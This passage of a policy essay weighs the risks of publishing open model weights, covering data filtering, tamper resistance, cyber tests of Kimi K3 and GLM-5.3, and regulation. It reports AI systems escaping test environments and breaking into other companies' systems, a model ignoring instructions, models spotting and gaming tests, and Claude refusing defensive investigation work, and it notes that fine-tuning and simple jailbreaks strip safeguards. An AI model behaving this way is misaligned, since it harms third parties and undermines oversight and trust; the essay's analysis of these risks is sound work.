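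Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment, using models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the larger models noticeably worse at tasks involving viral proteins but barely affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance with less than 0.5% as much data as the original training. Fine-tuning the largest model cost between $47 and $79.

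The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger ones. Finding the data could also be an obstacle, since some kinds of dangerous information, unlike most protein sequences, aren't public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that controlling access to the data may do more than filtering alone. They caution that they measured how well the models handled viral proteins, not how much harm anyone could do with the models.

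A more basic weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing information when asking the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question. Models protected by circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles their internal processing of harmful topics, did resist these open-book questions. But every safeguard and combination of safeguards the team tested failed when the models were both fine-tuned and given the summaries.

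The open-book result may make filtering look worse than it is. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper has already done part of the work without the model. A real project would also require the model to find and combine many sources. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than beginners at searching for answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models. As far as they know, nobody has tested this with large models.

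Filtering also seems to work best when the developer can remove a whole scientific field. It has done less for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity, and Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one version of filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss. Cybersecurity is especially hard to filter because the same knowledge helps people attack and defend systems. A model with no understanding of software flaws would also be a poor programmer, and programming is one of the main things people want from models like K3.

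### Training models to resist tampering

Developers can instead let the model learn the material and then train it so that the knowledge is hard to recover, but this approach has a poor record. Researchers who propose such defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best last several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. The more durable ones tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. Casper's group thought resistance might last longer if developers built it in during pretraining, and two later projects have tried versions of this.

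In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with between 113 million and about 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and the one also trained with the reversed steps needed 2.09 million.

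The advantage over filtering also grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, so an attacker would still have very little to do. The figure can't be compared with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams used different subjects and measures of recovery. The method might offer serious protection to a frontier model if the trend continued, but K3 is more than 2,000 times as large as the largest model tested, and nobody knows whether the trend would hold at that size.

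More precise filtering also helps, though less. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which achieved the same effect with less damage to useful knowledge. Their method also became more effective as models grew. In Glarou and Jaggi's comparison, roughly twice as much fine-tuning was needed at the largest model size after removing tokens as after removing whole documents.

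In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) directed knowledge of sensitive subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, into separate modules of a model during pretraining. Deleting a module removes the corresponding ability, so a developer could keep the complete model for trusted customers and publish a version without the sensitive parts. Supporting five versions took a fifth as much training as producing five separately filtered models. The method might make developers more willing to hold dangerous abilities back, since they would not have to give them up altogether. It probably doesn't make the published version any harder to retrain, because that version approximates a filtered model. The team has demonstrated the method only at small scale.

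### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, several of which concern testing as well as protection. To learn how dangerous an open-weight model could become, a developer has to test both the version it plans to release and the versions other people might make from it. Fine-tuning alone has many possible settings, and a safeguard that withstands one kind of modification may fail against another. There is no standard set of tests. The group isn't sure that anyone can make a model resistant enough to modification to meaningfully hinder misuse.

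Few developers report trying. The same group read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025. Six mentioned some safety-related selection of training data, but only IBM devoted a section to it. None mentioned training for resistance to tampering, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, had published tests of what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Some companies may have done more than they reported. The survey stops in October 2025, so it doesn't cover models released in 2026.

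Since then, at least one Chinese developer has described a more cautious release. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then offered it through an online service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release lets the developer learn from real use while it can still withhold the weights, but this protection ends once they are published.

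A developer could also keep some control by holding part of the model on its own servers, tying the model to particular secure hardware, or releasing the weights in encrypted form. The result would no longer be an open-weight model in the usual sense, and none of these options looks practical for a model like K3 yet. Encryption methods that let a model run while its weights stay secret can handle only tens of millions of parameters, according to Casper and colleagues, and splitting a model between two places slows it down.

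### Closed models fail too

Defenders of open weights can reply that closed models are less controlled than the table above suggests. A closed developer's filters and account checks don't stop everyone. Customers find prompts that get past the safeguards of closed models as well as open ones. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, and customers have used it to weaken refusals without having the weights. Closed developers caught some of the criminals and state-linked groups described in the *International AI Safety Report* using the developers' own services.

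A model's abilities can also leak through its answers. Forkast reported that on 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. In February, Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges with its models to Moonshot. If the accusation is right, some of Fable's abilities are now in published weights that Anthropic cannot recall. Anthropic's logs let it count the exchanges but did not prevent them. Distillation transfers a model's abilities only partly, though, and K3 remained far behind the leading American models on cyber tasks.

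Anyone who stole the weights of a closed model could run it without filters or logs, and the developer could not get the copy back. But a developer can guard against theft, and a thief may prefer to keep the model secret. Publication makes the weights available to everyone at once, including people who could not have stolen them.

Open and closed models differ only in degree on account checks, filters, refusals and monitoring, because closed developers apply these controls imperfectly and a careful hosting provider can apply most of them to an open-weight model. But only a closed model can be recalled. Its developer can stop serving it after misjudging it, or when a government orders its withdrawal, provided nobody has taken the weights.

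Developers have to judge a model's danger correctly before they publish its weights, and this is becoming harder. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should allow a wider margin for error when they plan to publish weights, and treat such a model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than one they plan to keep closed.

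## How much danger an open release adds

Releasing a dangerous model may add no danger if the people who might misuse it already have something just as good. A release's marginal risk is the danger it adds beyond what existing models, other software, published research and human experts already make possible. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, calls the concept central to many risk analyses but cautions that the results can mislead because it is hard to agree on what to compare a release with.

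### Many small additions

Suppose that 1,000 groups a year attempt a certain kind of cyberattack and 10 of them succeed without help from AI. A developer then publishes a model that raises the number of successes by a tenth, to 11. Another developer publishes a slightly better model, which raises it by a further tenth. If each later release does the same, 10 × 1.1<sup>*n*</sup> groups succeed each year after *n* releases.

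| Release | Successes before it | Successes after it | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.0 | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6th | 16.1 | 17.7 | 1.6 | 7.7 |
| 12th | 28.5 | 31.4 | 2.9 | 21.4 |

Together, the twelve releases have made successful attacks more than three times as common, though the twelfth developer can truthfully say that its own model made them only a tenth more common. Bengio and colleagues argue that real releases can likewise add up to a large increase in risk even if each one adds little. A government that compared each new model only with the previous one would have allowed all twelve.

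Measuring from a fixed date shows the total danger added by open releases, but not how much of it withholding one particular model would prevent. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3 private, hackers would have waited only about a month for a stronger open-weight model, because Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3, which proved better at hacking, around the end of August. But Moonshot's release may have influenced Zhipu's, since a company probably finds it easier to publish a powerful model when a competitor has just done so and nothing terrible has happened.

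Comparing K3 with closed models is harder because the closed models ran without their safeguards in these tests. By the time UK AISI / CAISI tested K3, four publicly released closed models had already completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. The best of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten, and K3 succeeded in one. But a criminal whom Claude refuses to help may find a weaker model more useful if it complies.

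Marginal risk also depends on who the attacker is. Zhang wants developers to describe the attacker they have in mind before they test a model, including technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An intelligence agency with its own hackers might gain little from K3 except speed, while a small gang might gain abilities it lacked.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

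Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous others could make it. They trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, which they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, a leading closed model, and rival open-weight models.

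One of the biology tests covered troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists rarely write down. According to Zhang, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below o3. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss after concluding that the model might slightly increase the biological abilities available from open-weight models but would not substantially advance the frontier. The altered version performed worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the level at which its own policy calls for stronger safeguards.

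That conclusion relies partly on comparing one new model with its rivals, so it has the same weakness as the twelve releases above. If R1 and K2 already answered these questions nearly as well as experts, gpt-oss added little danger, but open-weight models as a group may have become dangerous.

The study also could not show what a person could do with the model. Explaining why an experiment failed is easier than doing the experiment, and a biological attack needs materials, equipment and time as well as advice. OpenAI's researchers had more expertise and computing power than most criminals, so their test was demanding by 2025 standards, but anyone can apply newer methods to the same weights.

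Later evaluators have often tested models without first training them to be more harmful. UK AISI and CAISI did so with K3, and the security company Irregular did so with GLM-5.3. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model's safeguards to be mixed. Tests of a model as released help show what an ordinary user gets, but they may understate what a well-funded group could achieve with weeks of fine-tuning.

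### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published the weights about two weeks later, after selected security partners had tested it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as K3, which means many more groups could afford to run it. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models, even after launch. Zhipu gave up this kind of control when it published the weights, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged this in a post on X.

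Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged in September that GLM-5.3 was strong at building exploits, like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted for that reason. GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. These counts come from the hosting company Donweb's summary of the dispute, which includes Nathan Lambert's reply in Interconnects.

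Anthropic's team also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple methods, which worked between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Zhipu had described several layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party said in a joint report that removing the safeguards from a downloaded copy costs a few thousand dollars.

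Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but testers with no competing product also found a large improvement. On 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploit code was more than double that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Neither result shows that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a broader cyber index, so it may match Mythos only at building exploits.

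Irregular tested a different ability, planning and carrying out a long attack, by giving GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. In the successful runs, the model used its access to one application to reach internal services, found other routes through the network when it needed them, and wrote and repaired the scripts that extracted the data. Irregular had not recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model, though it had seen closed models make similar progress since GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

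Irregular also found that remembering code from training can inflate models' scores on some tests of finding software flaws. Testers often plant a flaw in well-known open-source code and ask the model to spot it. GLM-5.3 had seen much of that code in training and could reconstruct the original from memory, which contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model can find a planted flaw by comparing the code with the original it remembers, but this would not reveal a flaw that was already in the original. Closed models do the same, so the problem affects absolute scores more than comparisons between open and closed models.

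GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. This is a danger to the model's legitimate users rather than to victims of misuse. A business that lets such a model work on its systems cannot assume it will follow restrictions, and Irregular advised operators to monitor the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

GLM-5.3 looks like a larger step than the small ones in the table. If the tests are comparable, open-weight models took little more than a month to go from building no complete exploits for hard targets (K3, in July) to building them about as often as Mythos Preview (GLM-5.3).

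Even so, committing a real crime is harder than succeeding in a test. UK AISI and CAISI noted that their simulated network had no active defenders, carried no penalty for setting off alarms and contained a planted route through it. The model also started with access to the network. A real attacker has to get in, avoid notice and find a way to profit.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days of each other. According to public reports summarised by the House committees, the attacker used an open-source AI tool for penetration testing, developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. Penetration testers are specialists whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and software that speeds up their work can also help criminals.

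A tool of this kind combines a model with ordinary hacking programs. The programs scan systems and run attacks, while the model reads the results and suggests what to try next. The attacker still has to choose the targets and run the tool. The model might discover a flaw that nobody knew about, which would be evidence of a new danger from capable models. It might instead try familiar attacks on many systems faster than a person could, which would be more a sign that the banks had failed to fix known weaknesses.

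Even if the model did most of the work in the breaches, publishing its weights might not have mattered. DeepSeek sells access to its models through its own service, so an attacker could use one without downloading it. The breaches are evidence against open weights only if the attacker depended on a downloaded copy or an independent hosting provider, and could not have got similar help from a closed model. The House committees call South Korea "an early warning", but it is a clearer warning about AI-assisted crime than about open weights.

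Nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu published its weights. Lambert made this point in Interconnects and thought it weakened the case for banning open models. The South Korean breaches do not contradict him, since the reported model came from DeepSeek. But criminals need time to adopt a tool, investigators need time to trace an attack, and the developer has no logs from downloaded copies. The lack of attributed attacks so far is therefore evidence against predictions of an immediate wave, but it is of little use for predicting the following year.

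Lower running costs may add to the danger more slowly. GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and security researchers worried that it would let more criminals automate and personalise their attacks. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* lists several things attackers stand to gain, two of which already have documented examples. CrowdStrike, a security firm, has described attackers using AI to write the hidden programs that let them control a victim's machines, and Google has described attackers using it to generate short scripts for a particular operation as they need them.

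Saxe also expects attackers to search for zero-days, flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, without any AI company noticing. They could also use fine-tuned open-weight models to run long romance and investment scams on many victims at once with little human supervision. Unlike building exploits, these scams require only fluent conversation and patience, so a model well behind the frontier might be good enough. Saxe wants the debate to move beyond keeping the best models away from attackers.

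The clearest harm from open models so far is their use to make sexual abuse images of children. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, Stephen Casper cited the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that offenders favour open models for this purpose. They can run the models offline, where nobody can moderate or detect what they make. The lack of oversight matters more here than frontier capability, and withholding K3 would not have prevented this harm.

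### Biology

Cyberattacks are common, so a large increase would eventually show up in incident counts. Biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would be weak evidence that models had not made them easier. Judgements about biology therefore depend almost entirely on tests, and there is little public evidence on recent open-weight models. The joint assessment of K3 covered only cyber abilities, as did the studies of GLM-5.3 by Irregular and Anthropic. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is more than a year old and concerns much weaker models.

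There are indirect reasons for concern. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Many of those safeguards would not protect a downloaded copy. Zhang writes that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

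An unofficial reading of Epoch's general index put K3 slightly ahead of Opus 4.6. K3 might therefore know about as much biology as Opus 4.6, but general scores are a poor guide to particular abilities. K3 was much worse at building exploits than its general ranking suggested, and it could also be weaker or stronger than expected at biology. Opus 4.6 may itself have posed no biological danger, since the danger was not ruled out but was not shown to exist either.

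A human uplift trial would provide better evidence. Researchers would give one group a model and another group only the resources they would otherwise have, then compare how well they did on related but harmless laboratory tasks. This would measure marginal risk directly, at least for people like the participants. A trial with students over a few weeks would provide little evidence about an organised group with money and several years to spend. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

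The lack of tests on K3 is not evidence that it is dangerous, but publishing weights without testing for biological misuse is an irreversible decision made on little information. An error could be much worse than one in cybersecurity, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than patching a flaw in a browser, which programmers can do within days.

### What defenders and researchers gain

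The best-known example of a defender using an open-weight model followed an accident at OpenAI, a closed developer. In July 2026, two of its models escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face first asked Claude Opus and Claude Fable to help investigate. They refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish between studying an exploit and launching one. Hugging Face then worked out how the intrusion had happened with help from a compressed version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

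The benefits of an open release, like its dangers, should be judged by how much it adds. A closed developer could have approved Hugging Face in advance for fewer restrictions, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for some organisations. Such approval would reduce the added benefit of an open model for large, well-known defenders, but it would help less with volunteers who maintain small open-source projects, or with a company that discovers a break-in at night and has never applied for approval. Zhipu made a similar case for GLM-5.3, arguing that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams, and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws in their code.

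The same model may help attackers more than defenders, because defenders have to protect every way in and an attacker needs only one. A flaw also remains dangerous until everyone has installed the fix. Zhang cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term. Restricting access to a model for a time can help defenders get ahead. Fasano and colleagues say that selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before outsiders had a comparable model. If those organisations fixed the flaws in time, GLM-5.3 became less dangerous than it would have been in April.

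Open weights also make the dangers easier to study. Brookings argues that outsiders can examine and evaluate open-weight models more easily than closed ones. Nobody can read a model's intentions from its weights, but testers who have them do not need the developer's service or permission. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests on K3 because of how Moonshot was hosting it. Once the weights were public, any laboratory with suitable machines could run the rest.

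Other benefits are political. Brookings warns that a handful of closed developers could become powerful enough to shape regulation in their favour and keep out competitors. Lambert, in Interconnects, doubts that any one company could safely control such an important technology. Open weights give more organisations a say in how people use AI, including some that nobody would want to strengthen. The House committees also fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese developers, which could later change their terms or stop releasing new models. Companies could keep using the models they had already downloaded, so they would depend on the developers mostly for improvements.

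### How observers judged the danger

Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of regretting K3's release at roughly 10%. That is consistent with Ball's view that K3 made the world only slightly more dangerous. An autumn without major incidents could not confirm or refute the estimate. GLM-5.3's release has made the forecast harder to judge, because criminals who want an open-weight model for hacking now have a better one than K3. Any regret over K3 related to cyberattacks would have to come from what people did with it in its first weeks or from the example it set for other developers.

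Lambert went further in July, writing that the harm would be "relatively minor" if Anthropic released the weights of Mythos Preview then. He admitted that public evidence on cyber abilities was limited, and that many people he trusted at Anthropic saw more danger. GLM-5.3's release about six weeks later partly tested his claim. The lack of attributed attacks by October supports it, but defenders had already had months to prepare. Lambert also thought it would be seriously risky to publish a model that was alone at the frontier, as Mythos had been in April, and wanted the best models to stay closed for several months.

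Some people think the larger danger comes from the laboratories that build the most capable models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that nobody yet knows how to align AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, so large companies have no safe technology for amateurs to spoil. If the companies solved this problem, their models would be about six months ahead of the open ones and could help people prepare. The post therefore concludes that open-weight models probably pose only a limited threat of an AI takeover.

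The Hugging Face intrusion supports part of this argument, because closed models caused it while their developer was running them. Open-weight models can misbehave too, as GLM-5.3 did when it disregarded Irregular's instructions, and they often run on machines that nobody is watching closely. But if the danger is that an AI system escapes human control, the most capable models matter most, and those are closed.

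The argument is much weaker for crime. A criminal needs only a model that is good enough and willing to help, and a six-month lead protects people only if they use the time to get ready. Lambert thinks three, six or nine months is a very short time to prepare. AI companies and software makers used part of the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in important programs. It is less clear what anyone could do in a few months to prepare for an open-weight model that gave a novice real help with a biological weapon.

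## Which rules can reach the decision to publish

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, one organisation holds the file, and a government with authority over that organisation can order tests, set conditions or forbid the release. Afterwards, a regulator must deal with everyone who holds or hosts a copy. The law is therefore strongest just before release, but only the developer's own government can be sure of being able to act then. For Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3, that was the Chinese government. The United States and the European Union could at most have threatened to restrict the company's business with their own citizens.

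### American export law

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule on exports of AI chips and models. CCID's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a Chinese translation, describes the rule's new control on weights as covering certain advanced closed-weight models with both civilian and military uses. Developers would have needed a licence to send those models' weights anywhere in the world, but the rule did not apply to weights a developer had already published. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect and had not replaced it by August 2026.

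The exemption made some sense, since requiring a licence to export a file that anyone can download would achieve nothing. But it also left out the least reversible kind of export, because a company that would have needed a licence to give its weights to one foreign partner could have published them to everyone without one. Cheung and Wang quote two Chinese legal scholars who argue that American law still treats an upload to Hugging Face, an American company, as publication, and that Chinese models can therefore spread through it without obstruction.

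The Commerce Department has been much tougher on closed models. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The department had withdrawn the order by 6 July, when a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), reported the withdrawal.

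The order may not have been legally sound, because a foreigner who types questions into a hosted model receives answers, not the weights. It still took effect at once because Anthropic ran the service and could turn it off. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, the same order would have stopped Anthropic's own service but left every downloaded copy running. This power can also be blunt, since an order about foreigners cut off Americans too.

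Cheung and Wang conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights, but it may have one for American developers. If the department can demand a licence for access to a closed model, it could probably send a similar letter to an American company about to publish a model's weights. Such a letter would have little effect on Moonshot, which trains its models and decides on releases in Beijing.

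### A review that skips open weights

The Trump administration also runs a voluntary safety review of new models but has published very little about it. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), written in August, says that the review apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association. The campaign aimed to stop officials who had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea but thinks the campaign won too much and that the review should cover open-weight models.

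MacCarthy's best example is Meta. During a security test, a mistake by the testing company gave Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason why that business decision should exempt the new version from the tests that the old one needed. Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

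Tests of an open-weight model can directly inform the decision to publish if testers first remove the safeguards and measure what the model does without them, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. This answers people who defend the exemption, who often say that testing is pointless because anyone can strip out the safeguards that the testers approved. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too.

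Such a review also needs a consequence for models that fail. MacCarthy wants the government to outlaw dangerous models that fail their assessments. He says the present programme is voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate have to worry about export controls. That threat works less well on a Beijing company that has already decided to give its model away than it does on Anthropic and Meta.

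### Whether weights are speech

An American law that made developers get permission before publishing weights would probably be challenged in court. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American judges are especially suspicious of rules that block publication in advance. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export rules for encryption programs, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

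It is less clear that the First Amendment protects weights than source code, which people write and read, because a training algorithm produces the weights and nobody can read a trillion of them. But researchers also publish weights so that others can check and build on their work, which looks more like scientific communication. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

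Older law on film censorship suggests what those protections might be. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof, and get a prompt ruling from a judge. Under a similar review of weights, officials could delay a release for a few weeks while they tested the model, but they could not block it indefinitely just because they felt uneasy about it. That is a limitation when the danger is biological and the evidence is thin. A law that only required developers to test their models and report the results would probably be easier to defend, though companies might also object to the reporting requirement as compelled speech.

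### Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It exempts free and open-source models from some of the paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they plan to publish the weights.

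A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to comply with the Act. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code recommends the same core safety measures before release for open and closed models. For open-weight models, which developers can hardly monitor after release, it puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that build on them. Mistral, the French company best known for open weights, reportedly committed to the code. Neither the Act nor the code forbids publishing a capable model.

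California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires less. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and release a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment with each new frontier model. An open-weight developer of that size has the same duties as a closed one. The state can fine a company that breaks the law, but the law doesn't give it the power to stop a release.

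Rules based on training compute may miss the developers in question. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Very large models usually activate only a small share of their parameters at a time. A hypothetical model that activates 50 billion and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about

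6 × (5 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

That is just under the European threshold and about an eleventh of California's. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, perhaps enough to cross the European threshold. Still, a developer that follows the leaders can come close to matching them with less compute, and so stay below a threshold that covers them.

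Even where the law covers a Chinese developer, enforcement depends on what the company has to lose. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw the model from the market. Moonshot sells subscriptions and access to its service abroad, so it has some foreign revenue to lose. A developer that only publishes model weights has much less. A developer could also try to exclude Europe from its licence, as Tencent has done with some of its Hunyuan models. Careful European companies would then avoid the model, but others could still download it.

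MacCarthy would allow a model into the American market only if it complied with American safety rules, whether it was open or closed, foreign or domestic. He thinks this would give Beijing a reason to cooperate on narrow technical dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Barring a model from a market involves the companies that distribute and host it, so the threat of exclusion depends on rules that apply after publication.

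### What Beijing considered in July

China's government had the most direct power over K3 and chose not to use it. Reuters reported in early July 2026 that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) adds that the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law, according to Cheung and Wang. The talks continued after K3 was announced. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) cites a Financial Times report of 21 July that the Commerce Ministry was still consulting AI and chip companies.

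On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that observers who thought this settled the question read too much into one line. Xi mentioned openness under the first of his four points, but the second was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he closed by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source also dates from a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Webster thinks Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them.

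Ball was surprised that Beijing allowed the release. Cheung and Wang give several national-interest reasons for allowing it. China has far less computing power than the United States, and publishing models lets developers around the world help improve them. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a model whose weights they have. Banks, ministries and the military can run an open-weight model offline on secret data without depending on a supplier who might cut them off. A senior engineer at Zhipu also told them that few people have enough machines to threaten China with a model of this size, and that the one country that does, the United States, already has better models. This argument is weaker for GLM-5.3, which is much smaller than K3 and better at hacking.

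Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy. Someone who used a model to stir up opposition would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms, which check identities and watch what users post. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger.

### The October draft

On 16 October China's Commerce and Science Ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue that governs technology exports. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to announcement No. 48 of 2026, carried in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that the catalogue has two lists. Companies may not export anything on the first and need approval to export anything on the second.

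The proposed bans cover AI systems that write and mutate malicious code and large models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Tools that use AI to look for software flaws would go on the restricted list, as would models of any size trained on "important data", a less sensitive category.

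Size and ability matter for other models. Yuyuan Tantian's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), from a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, gives examples of the thresholds in the draft, such as more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and ability among the top ten in the world. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) mentions only the parameter threshold. Neither says whether a model has to cross one threshold or all of them. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and GLM-5.3 has 320 billion, so a rule that relied on parameters would cover K3 but miss GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking.

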